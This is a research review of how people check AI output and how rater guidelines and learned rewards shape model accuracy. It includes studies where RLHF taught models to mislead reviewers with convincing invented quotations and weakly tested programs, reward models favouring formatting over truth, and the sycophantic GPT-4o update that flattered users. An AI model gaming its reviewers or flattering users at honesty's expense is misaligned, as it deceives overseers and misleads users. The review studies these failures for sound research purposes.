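Meaning errors made up a larger share of the errors left by the specialists than of those left by the translators, although we might have expected the specialists to protect the meaning and the translators the language. This is partly because the scheme classes terminology as language, even though a wrong technical term can mislead a reader about the content. The specialists also left fewer errors in total, 131 compared with 190, so their larger share of meaning errors isn't necessarily a larger number. The sample is also small, and every error rated as critical in the edited texts came from one translator's version of one abstract.

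The kind of text also affects what post-editors change. *Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied professional corrections of translations from English into Sinhala, Sri Lanka's most widely spoken language. Stylistic changes were optional. In a sample of 200 edited literary passages, 49.5% had only stylistic changes, while edits to news mostly fixed spelling and punctuation. GPT-5.2 classified the literary sample, and three native speakers, who agreed fairly well with one another, checked 100 of its classifications.

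Editors made about 25 changes per 100 words in the literary translations, compared with about eight in the news. The number of edits reflects the editors' freedom and taste as well as the number of errors, since about half of the literary passages in the sample had only stylistic changes. The difference in edits therefore doesn't show that the literary translations were three times as bad.

### Code from an AI system

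Reviewing code resembles editing, except that a reviewer can often run the program to see whether it works. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to repair three small Java programs. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had written the faulty parts. The researchers told only half of the participants where the code came from. Everyone had 20 minutes per program and could use Copilot for help.

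Participants who were told that an AI system wrote the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for those who were not told. They also had longer total eye fixations, at 254 seconds per program against 207, and reported more effort. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI system wrote the code.

A higher repair rate may not come from closer reading, because the informed group also appeared to use Copilot more often during the repairs, which may have helped them write the corrections. Some bugs required much less checking than others. In a zoo program, Copilot's code gave lions feathers, which any reader could recognise as wrong. It also set the wrong default conservation status for lions, which participants had to check against the task instructions. Several participants said they expected Copilot to get syntax right and logic wrong, and one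 said they would look harder at the logic in AI-generated code.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of such expectations by using code that people had written before AI programming assistants became common. In the study, 32 software professionals from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. A label attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label, so any difference in their reading came from the label and not the code.

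The label increased fixation time, especially on complex code. On one six-line passage, reviewers spent about 5 seconds longer than the usual 15, and on a 25-line passage they spent 15 seconds longer, an increase of 60%. The label made little difference on very short, simple passages.

Yet the reviews were no more thorough by the researchers' measure, which was the length of saccades, the jumps between fixations. They took short jumps to indicate line-by-line reading and long ones to indicate scanning. The jumps averaged about 85 to 110 pixels with or without the label. Several participants had said they reviewed the labelled code more carefully, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that this care meant spending more time on the code, not inspecting it more closely.

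Jump length is a narrow measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who reads a function twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length, but could find a bug on the second reading. Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, some to check the code against it and others to understand the code. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the prompt, or from the highlighting.

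The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score how many the reviewers found, and told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra time was useful. In the 2024 study, participants who looked longer also fixed more bugs, which suggests that it might be, but the participants in that study were students repairing code that really did come from Copilot.

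In interviews, 20 of the 32 reviewers said they applied the same criteria to all the code, and the other 12 said they looked for different faults when they saw the label. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. Two reviewers could therefore spend the same time on a labelled function but check it for different errors.

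### What professional graders give as reasons

For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to compare finished pieces of work from their own occupation, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. The graders saw the request and its reference files, but not who or what had produced each piece. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. They explained their choices in writing, and the researchers grouped these explanations by the main reason a model's work had lost to a human's.

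The most common reason work by Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost to the human's was that it didn't follow the instructions. GPT-5's work lost mainly because of formatting errors, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 made the fewest accuracy errors. Claude did best overall, with reviewers judging 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better. It was strongest in presentation, while GPT-5 was strongest in accuracy, which the researchers described as including following instructions as well as calculating correctly.

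Graders who put presentation before accuracy would produce this pattern, but many of the formatting faults were more serious than a missing header or too much bold text. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the researchers called egregious formatting errors. A client couldn't use such a document, however accurate its figures. GPT-5 did better than Claude on text-only tasks, though those tasks also came from different occupations.

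The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to inspect its layouts and check its work for correctness. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from better content, since the prompt covered correctness as well as layout.

The reasons also don't cover everything graders noticed. Each loss received only one label, even if the grader disliked both a slide's layout and its arithmetic. Graders could mention only the errors they had found, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easier to miss than a black square. Other professionals who rated the severity of GPT-5's failures called about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In about 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

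Such careful review takes up most of the time that a model could save. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do one of these tasks themselves and 109 minutes for a first review of a model's attempt. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but the estimated speedup fell to 1.12 times once Patwardhan and colleagues included the time for review and for redoing unsatisfactory work by hand.

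### What expertise changes

Expertise makes some properties easier to check but doesn't help with others. A professional writer recognises a cliché at once, but her training doesn't help her check the date of a canal. Experts also sometimes disagree with each other. When three LAMP writers edited the same paragraphs, the overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap, and only 0.23 when counting only passages they marked for the same reason. GDPval's graders agreed in 71% of their comparisons, even with an hour or more to decide.

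In code review, experience also affects what reviewers expect to go wrong. The professionals who distrusted AI searched for faulty logic because they had seen AI tools misunderstand requests. Neither eye-tracking study compared experts with beginners, so neither can show whether experienced reviewers catch more errors.

Of these studies, only the translation study had people with different expertise correct the same texts, and the specialists clearly missed less. But Minder and colleagues had encouraged the specialists to work on abstracts of their own publications, so their advantage may come from knowing what they had meant to say as well as from knowing the field. The specialists still left 68 faulty passages unchanged.

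## What rating guidelines tell raters to put first

A specialist who spots a false claim still has to decide how much it counts against an answer that is otherwise clear and complete. Developers give raters written guidelines for such decisions. Most guidelines list the qualities of a good answer, often in order of importance, and explain what to do when two answers seem equal. Some also tell raters when to search for evidence or skip a task. These rules affect how raters spend their time, because a rater has little reason to check a date if an error in it can't change the verdict.

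### Which quality comes first

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The researchers were exploring ways to give those two qualities more weight in training, mainly by having the model refuse some requests, but they saw a risk that it would also refuse innocuous ones.

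In its early work, Anthropic did not tell raters which quality to put first. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked workers to pick the "more helpful and honest" of two responses and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that many varied judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

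The rating guidelines for OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, state that "Factual accuracy and helpfulness are first and foremost" (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). That rule doesn't help a rater when the two conflict, but the guidelines settle one common case by ranking a reply that admits to not knowing the answer below a correct reply and above an incorrect one.

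These older documents don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic instructs raters today. A more recent and much longer guideline comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference* and told raters to consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. They also said that length and complexity should normally not directly affect the choice.

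NVIDIA's guideline puts helpfulness first, as OpenAI did for its training data, but defines it as an overall score that already takes correctness into account, so a false date lowers it. OpenAI treated truthfulness as a separate and less important quality. Mercor, a company that supplies human raters, offers its clients a sample guideline (*Example RLHF guidelines*, undated) that ranks helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness "in that order". It defines a helpful output as one that follows the instructions and helps solve the task. A rater could reasonably mark a wrong answer down for helpfulness, or only for accuracy.

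Some recent projects have deliberately let raters decide what to put first. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to follow their own opinions instead of an external standard. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 annotators compare long research reports on four dimensions with no fixed weights. The researchers wanted the data to show how people trade off those dimensions, and how the balance changes from one request to another, rather than only whether raters could apply preset weights.

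Two other papers favour giving raters more guidance. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many projects don't specify how to judge answers, especially when the raters are experts, and expect the reward model to learn the criteria from the raters' choices. But experts also take shortcuts when they judge citations, so the paper suggests either giving raters clear rules for citations or providing tools that show them the key passages of a source. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends that developers who need an overall judgement give raters explicit weights, such as "prioritize accuracy over fluency".

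The case for letting raters decide how much each criterion counts is strong when they can see everything they are weighing. A rater who prefers a short report to a thorough one has expressed a real preference. But if she prefers a report because she didn't notice that its central figure is false, she hasn't chosen to give up accuracy for something else.

### One comparison under several guidelines

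Suppose a pupil preparing a school talk asks who built the Suez Canal, when it opened and why it mattered, and a rater who knows it opened in 1869 compares two answers. Answer A is friendly, has a heading for each point and explains the effect on shipping well, but says the canal opened in 1867. Answer B gives the correct year and covers the other points accurately in three flat sentences.

The rater should choose A under OpenAI's order of priorities for training data, because A is clearer and fuller and the false date counts against truthfulness, which ranks lower. She might object that a talk with the wrong date doesn't help the pupil, in which case even this order could favour B. Under the order for final evaluation, she should normally choose B.

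As an exception, however, the evaluation instructions told raters to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. A school talk isn't high-stakes, so the verdict depends on how the rater interprets "much" and "slightly". The pupil asked for the date, so getting it wrong is more than a slight fault. If she had asked only why the canal mattered, the date would have been a minor detail, and the rater could have preferred A under the same exception.

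| Guideline | Relevant rule | Verdict if the rater knows the date |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training data | Helpfulness above truthfulness | A |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Truthfulness above helpfulness, with an exception | B |
| OpenAssistant | Accuracy and helpfulness both first | Probably B |
| HelpSteer3 | An entirely correct answer is "much better" than one with a major mistake | B, by the widest margin |
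| *Cultivating Pluralism* | The rater's own opinion | Either |

NVIDIA's raters also had to judge how much errors mattered instead of counting them. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. The other gets both details right but names England. Raters should prefer the first answer, despite its having more errors, because it gets the main point right.

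All the verdicts in the table assume that the rater knows when the canal opened. If she doesn't know and doesn't check, A will probably look better under every guideline. If everyone who misses the error votes for A, the plain answer's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{B wins})=P(\text{catch})\times P(\text{error decides the vote}\mid\text{catch})$$

If 9% of raters catch the error, as in the earlier hypothetical example, B gets 9 votes in 100 under a strict truthfulness-first rule and none under a strict helpfulness-first rule. If a compulsory search raised the catch rate to 60%, B would get 60 votes under the truthfulness-first rule but still none under the other. An error therefore has much effect on the vote only if raters check for it and the guidelines put truthfulness first.

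### Ties, length and format

Many comparisons have no obvious winner, and guidelines differ on how raters should handle them. Bai and colleagues told workers to press a button near the middle of the scale if both responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. The researchers then excluded all comparisons with the weakest level of preference, including these near-ties, from the training data.

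When answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, OpenAI's evaluators were to give the lower rank to whichever was more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. The 2026 project on research reports did not allow ties.

NVIDIA's raters had to slightly prefer the shorter of two answers they judged otherwise equal. This rule works against the preference for long answers found in public votes, but only in those ties. If a rater hasn't checked two accounts of a canal's history, she may judge them equal when one has a false date. She must then prefer the shorter account, even if it is the one with the false date.

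OpenAssistant told its volunteers not to rank replies by length, but the page where volunteers wrote replies had a progress bar meant to encourage longer ones.

Several guidelines also tell raters to reward format. OpenAssistant told its raters to penalise replies that were hard to read for lack of formatting. NVIDIA told its raters to generally prefer answers that used paragraphs, lists and tables well, and to call an answer "much better" if there were major differences in readability and formatting. A major factual mistake called for the same verdict, so if one answer was well formatted but false and the other was true but badly formatted, either could qualify as "much better". The order of criteria resolves this conflict in favour of the true answer, if the rater remembers to apply it. In datasets like these, a preference for headings and lists may only mean that raters followed their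 instructions.

### When to search and when to skip

In its detailed instructions, Anthropic told workers to fact-check specific claims and to be very careful not to reward the assistant for saying something false. It also warned them that the assistant had no internet access and often invented web addresses. But Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Workers probably checked other claims even less, since most take longer to check than clicking a link.

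OpenAssistant had stricter rules for checking accuracy when volunteers labelled a single reply than when they ranked several. Volunteers labelling a reply had to research whether it was accurate and skip it if they couldn't tell. The separate instructions for ranking put accuracy first but repeated neither rule, though the ranking page let volunteers mark all the replies as factually incorrect. Rankings need more checking because they involve more replies, and rankings were the data meant for training reward models.

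NVIDIA's raters could use a search engine to check facts, but not AI tools such as ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues say they encouraged searching, though the guideline doesn't require it. Raters must also leave their fact-checking links out of their written explanations, so a supervisor who reads "@Response 1 is more accurate" can't tell whether the rater looked anything up. Chang and colleagues had a record of each check because their workers pasted in the links.

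Some skip rules remove whole subjects. NVIDIA's raters had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and any that required knowledge of events after July 2024. People without medical training may be poor judges of a drug dose, so the rule avoids some bad labels. But a reward model can't learn from this dataset to recognise errors in medical advice, which could do serious harm. OpenAI's evaluators kept high-stakes tasks and judged them more strictly, because the exception for helpful but slightly untruthful answers didn't apply to them.

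Other rules let raters decide what to skip. In the eye-tracking study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, which adapted OpenAssistant's guidelines, participants could skip up to 15 of 45 prompts. Skipping avoids guesses, but it leaves the topics people find hardest to check with the fewest labels. If skipping isn't allowed, unsure raters have to guess, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that their forced answers may not reflect any preference at all.

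A third option is for raters to keep the task and record their doubt. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA's earlier project, gave raters a "Not confident/Unsure" box for cases where they couldn't verify key information. HelpSteer3's published rating form no longer has it. The 2026 guideline for research reports has an optional confidence rating, and low-confidence pairs go back for another round of annotation. Recording doubt seems better than skipping the task or guessing, although it can't help when a rater is confident and wrong.

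### Do raters follow the guidelines?

The dead links at Anthropic show how far practice can depart from written instructions. NVIDIA's data are more systematic evidence, because its raters had to explain each preference in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues searched these explanations for words associated with each quality. About 49% contained a word linked to correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", and almost exactly as many contained one linked to clarity or format. In science and mathematics tasks, the figure for correctness was 62%.

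Words about length appeared in 31% of explanations, even though length was supposed to decide only ties. But the list of length words included "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough", which raters may have used to praise completeness. The correctness list also included broad words, such as "informative", "missing" and "understand". The counts show only what raters thought was worth mentioning, and a rater could call an answer accurate without checking its facts.

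Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA had raters score each answer for correctness, length and several other qualities. Correctness correlated at 0.94 with overall helpfulness, and length at only 0.06. The raters may have been closely following a guideline to put correctness first, but the same person gave both scores, so a halo effect could also have raised the correlation. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors had little weight, but they measured something different. NVIDIA's correctness score also covers completeness, and it reflects only the errors that raters noticed.

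Clearer guidelines seem to make raters more consistent. Agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.47 to 0.71 (1 is perfect) as NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified awkward cases, such as how to judge an answer to an unclear request. The clarifications don't explain the whole increase, because Scale AI also reviewed the work and removed annotations from people it didn't trust or who often disagreed with others. Final filtering raised agreement to 0.79, by which point the two companies had excluded about half of all the annotations.

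Filtering for agreement can also discard the judgement of a rater who checked the facts. NVIDIA collected three to five judgements for each HelpSteer3 comparison and kept the three that agreed most. Suppose five people compare the two answers about the canal. Four don't check the date and call A "better", while the fifth looks it up and calls B "much better". The filter drops her judgement as an outlier, and the dataset records a unanimous preference for the answer with the wrong date. The filter also removes careless and eccentric votes, which may be far more common, but it can't separate them from hers because it compares raters only with one another.

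Raters who follow the same written rules can also develop different habits. Those hired through Scale AI mostly rated one answer "better" than the other, while those hired through Translated, who handled the multilingual tasks, mostly gave ratings close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual requests may have been easier, so the answers differed less.

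Hiring tests also affect which rules raters are good at following. OpenAI chose its raters by how well they recognised and handled sensitive content and how often they agreed with researchers' rankings. None of its four selection criteria directly measured how many false claims an applicant could catch.

### Pay and workload

The way a project pays its raters determines who bears the cost of checking. Suppose a rater earns $2 per comparison and takes four minutes to read and judge each one, or $30 an hour. If she spends another four minutes looking up a date, her pay for that comparison falls to $15 an hour. A rater paid by the hour loses no pay by checking, but her employer gets fewer comparisons for the money.

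About half of Anthropic's roughly 30 regular workers came from Upwork, where they could be paid by the hour, and the rest came from Mechanical Turk, which paid by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons. Bai and colleagues say that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations, and that it was easier to encourage very high-quality ones on platforms with hourly pay. Anthropic did raise the rate for tasks that took longer because the model was slow. The Mechanical Turk workers also chose to take on more tasks, so speed explains only part of the gap in output. Anthropic didn't compare how many errors the two groups caught.

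The contractor for *Cultivating Pluralism* set raters' pay at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The raters gave their own opinions, so the results can't show whether better pay leads to more fact-checking.

The amount of work in each task also limits how much checking a rater can do. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. This collects data efficiently, since nine ranked outputs yield 36 pairs, but verifying all nine would mean looking up many claims. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA cut the number of answers per prompt from four to two to reduce raters' mental load.

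NVIDIA's later guideline added a lot of writing. For each HelpSteer3 task, raters scored both answers on five scales and considered 12 checkboxes for each. They then wrote 50 to 250 words about each answer and 10 to 50 comparing them, for a total of 110 to 550. The guideline specifies how the explanations should begin and forbids grammatical errors, but doesn't say how long to spend checking facts. Having to justify a score may make raters read more carefully, but it also takes time they could have spent on a search. A supervisor can notice a badly written explanation much more easily than a rater's failure to search.

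Working conditions might affect raters' preferences as well as their effort. Anthropic had a second group of workers who mainly tried to provoke harmful responses. People who do distressing work for a long time might come to prefer a different tone, for example, and if many raters' preferences shifted the same way, averaging their votes wouldn't remove the effect. To test this hypothesis, a developer could give raters the same pairs of answers before and after such work and compare their choices with those of a group that spent the same time on ordinary tasks.

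## What models learn from unevenly checked feedback

If raters seldom check facts, whether from lack of time or unclear guidelines, accuracy has little weight in the reward learned from their choices. How accurate the model becomes then depends mostly on whether accurate answers also tend to look good to raters.

### A reward with two parts

Let *V* stand for an answer's visible quality, meaning everything a rater can judge from the page, such as layout, fluency and tone. Let *F* stand for its factual quality. A simple learned reward adds the two:

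$$r=w_V V+w_F F$$

The weight $w_F$ is large if raters often catch false claims and vote against them, and small if they don't.

Measure each quality in standard deviations among the answers that the model gives before this training, so the average answer starts at zero on both. Suppose the two qualities follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. Training with the Kullback–Leibler penalty, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. High-scoring answers become more common, and the averages shift by

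$$\Delta V=\frac{w_V+\rho w_F}{\tau},\qquad \Delta F=\frac{w_F+\rho w_V}{\tau}$$

Accuracy's own weight therefore raises it, while the reward for visible quality raises or lowers it depending on the correlation. The table shows the changes when $w_V$ is 0.8, $w_F$ is 0.2 and τ is 1.

| Correlation ρ | Visible quality | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.90 | +0.60 | +0.84 |
| 0 | +0.80 | +0.20 | +0.68 |
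| −0.25 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.60 |
| −0.5 | +0.70 | −0.20 | +0.52 |

The reward rises in every row, so a developer can't tell from the reward alone whether accuracy is rising or falling. The correlation would be positive for a model that writes full, well-organised histories of the canals it has good information about and thin ones of the rest, and negative for a model that makes its histories more impressive by adding exact dates, many of them wrong.

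If raters catch enough false dates to raise $w_F$ to 0.5, accuracy in the last row rises by 0.1 instead of falling by 0.2. But checking can't help much if the model can't be more accurate. A model without access to the canal's opening date can only guess, so training has few accurate answers to reinforce.

### From a few biased pairs to a biased model

*From Lists to Emojis* traces how preferences for visible features, such as length and formatting, pass from human votes to reward models and then to the language models trained on them. In 49,865 votes from Arena, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected averaged 160. The preferred answers also used bold text, lists and exclamation marks more often. The length gap was larger for GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, where the answers it preferred averaged 325 words and the ones it rejected averaged 239. GPT-4 also favoured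 emoji and links, which the human voters did not. GPT-4 and the human voters judged different answers, which may explain part of the difference in their preferences.

In a second test, the researchers took answers that had a given formatting feature, removed it without changing the wording, and had AI judges and reward models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. A judge with no preference about format would pick the formatted version half the time. The table shows the percentage of the time each of four judges picked it, with ties counted as half.

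| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emoji | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 62 |

People did not judge these pairs, so the only evidence about people's preferences comes from the votes. The last column is harder to interpret because deleting a link also removes information. The reward models differ widely, and trying to correct one bias can worsen another. OffsetBias was made by further training FsfairX on data designed to remove several biases other than format. It prefers bold text less than FsfairX does, but it prefers lists more.

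To find out how much biased data it takes to create such a preference, the researchers started with UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They selected about 71,600 pairs with a clear difference in score and removed those containing the format they were testing. A reward model trained on the remaining data picked the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that one had a list, always marking that one as better. Adding 0.14%, at most about 100 pairs, raised the figure to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, 0.14% had little effect, but 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

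So few pairs had such a large effect partly because the researchers had deleted all the natural pairs containing the format, so nothing in the data counteracted them. Real votes are less one-sided, since people sometimes reject the formatted answer. The experiment shows how easily a reward model picks up a preference for format, but not how strong that preference would be with ordinary votes.

Later training amplified the preference. In one experiment, a Llama 3 model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst answer to each, and the researchers trained the Llama model on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. The Llama model then used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model had been trained on the cleaned data.

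The effect was stronger when the language model kept writing new answers during training and the reward model kept scoring them. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model was about as biased as one trained in a single pass on all 60,000, and further rounds added to the bias. Reinforcement learning, which also scores new answers throughout, produced more bias than the single pass as well. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer, and every round rewards it again. The experiments counted formatting in the trained models' answers but did not test whether the answers had become less accurate.

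### Training that makes errors harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy and human approval before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reading task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. The researchers determined which answers were correct from the verdicts of readers without a time limit, and which programs were correct by running an average of 34 tests on each.

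The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage beside it. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. For 250 questions, each group judged outputs from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them, and earned more for correct verdicts.

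Training barely changed how often the models were right, but reviewers approved their outputs more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two reading experiments and by 14.3 in programming. The table shows how often reviewers approved a wrong output and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|
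| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to about 35%. Reviewers had three minutes for a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, they would get through about a fifth of it. They used the full time both before and after the model was trained, so giving up sooner doesn't explain the drop. The untrained model often supported wrong answers with irrelevant or contradictory arguments. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations more convincing.

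Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward to imitate uneven checking. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. In one example, a trained model's program passed all four tests that a reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. After training, incorrect programs were also less readable, so reviewers relied more on running tests and less on understanding the code.

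For comparison, the researchers trained models on the true answers or the full set of tests. Accuracy rose, and reviewers' approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

### The critique and the reply

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reports two faults in the code for the reading task. During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage.

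Because the passage was missing, the language model had few ways to become more accurate, and the reward model had almost no basis for weighting accuracy in the two-part reward. That left persuasiveness as the main thing to reward. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the experiment that used Arena votes, giving both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

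The older model or its prompts seem to have contributed to the original pattern, along with the missing text. When the critics removed the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The critics, however, write that the original pattern was "entirely due to" the missing information.

The original researchers replied that they limited the information on purpose. Raters with little time can't check every answer against a long article, and withholding the article from the reward model simulates that limit. The researchers also said that training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

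Their argument about the reward model is reasonable up to a point, because real raters do approve claims they haven't checked. But a rater with three minutes and the passage on her screen can find some errors, while a reward model without the passage can find almost none. The argument also doesn't justify shortening the language model's passages, which has nothing to do with how raters work.

Chandna and colleagues' rerun shows that reward and accuracy can rise together when the relevant text is available. They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the remaining wrong answers would be easier or harder to catch. A model that is right 72% of the time could still give very persuasive arguments for its wrong answers. The researchers also didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

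### Users' approval and the GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading answers, and note that this has happened in real products. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from annotators' judgements.

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty is usually called sycophancy.

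The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In the simple model above, adding a term for agreeableness lowers accuracy whenever agreeable answers are less often true, even if the other weights stay the same.

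A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, usually without a second answer to compare it with or instructions about what to value. A paid rater may have guidelines that put truth first, and may find flattery less persuasive when it's aimed at someone else. But OpenAI doesn't say what its primary signal consisted of, so we can't conclude from the episode that paid raters would have resisted the same answers.

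The timing of feedback also matters. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can give a thumbs-up to encouragement to leave her job and regret it days later, but the rating stays in the data. *RLHS* (2026) tries to address this by collecting feedback after simulating an answer's consequences. On TruthfulQA and two other tests of trustworthiness, models trained this way did better than models trained with ordinary RLHF.

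OpenAI's automated evaluations of a GPT-4o update generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. None of the evaluations the company used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

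By paying attention to style, the testers therefore noticed a sign of a real problem that the measurements had missed. Tone is easy to judge, and here the change in tone was a symptom of the fault. But the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI says that some of them were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, which could also mean that this change distracted them from the underlying problem.

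OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about one of the several earlier GPT-4o updates that turned out to be harmless, so the episode gives no false alarm rate for such impressions. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns, even when trials with users look good.

### Reward models that correct for format

The simplest way to stop a reward model from learning to prefer a format is to delete every training pair that contains it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, this removed 57% of the pairs, and the resulting reward model picked the better answer less often.

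The researchers then trained a reward model to give each answer a quality score and a format score, whose sum predicts which answer wins. A penalty pushes the quality score's correlation with the number of bold words or list items toward zero and strengthens the format score's correlation with that number. The quality score can then be used alone as the reward.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a different method, called DIR, in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They train a small classifier to predict, from the reward model's internal representations, which answer in a pair is longer or has more formatting. They train the reward model to predict raters' choices while giving the classifier as little information as possible. Unlike a penalty on correlation, this can also remove nonlinear relationships.

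The first two columns of the table show what percentage of the time each reward model picked the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer, so 50 is ideal. The other columns show its accuracy on parts of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can identify the better of two answers.

| Correction | Lists | Bold text | Reasoning | Safety | Hard chat | Easy chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
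| None | 92.5 | 89.0 | 85.1 | 83.1 | 71.4 | 98.3 |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 52.5 | 49.0 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 92.2 |
| Two scores | 53.0 | 50.5 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 72.8 | 97.2 |
| DIR | 52.0 | 51.2 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 93.0 |

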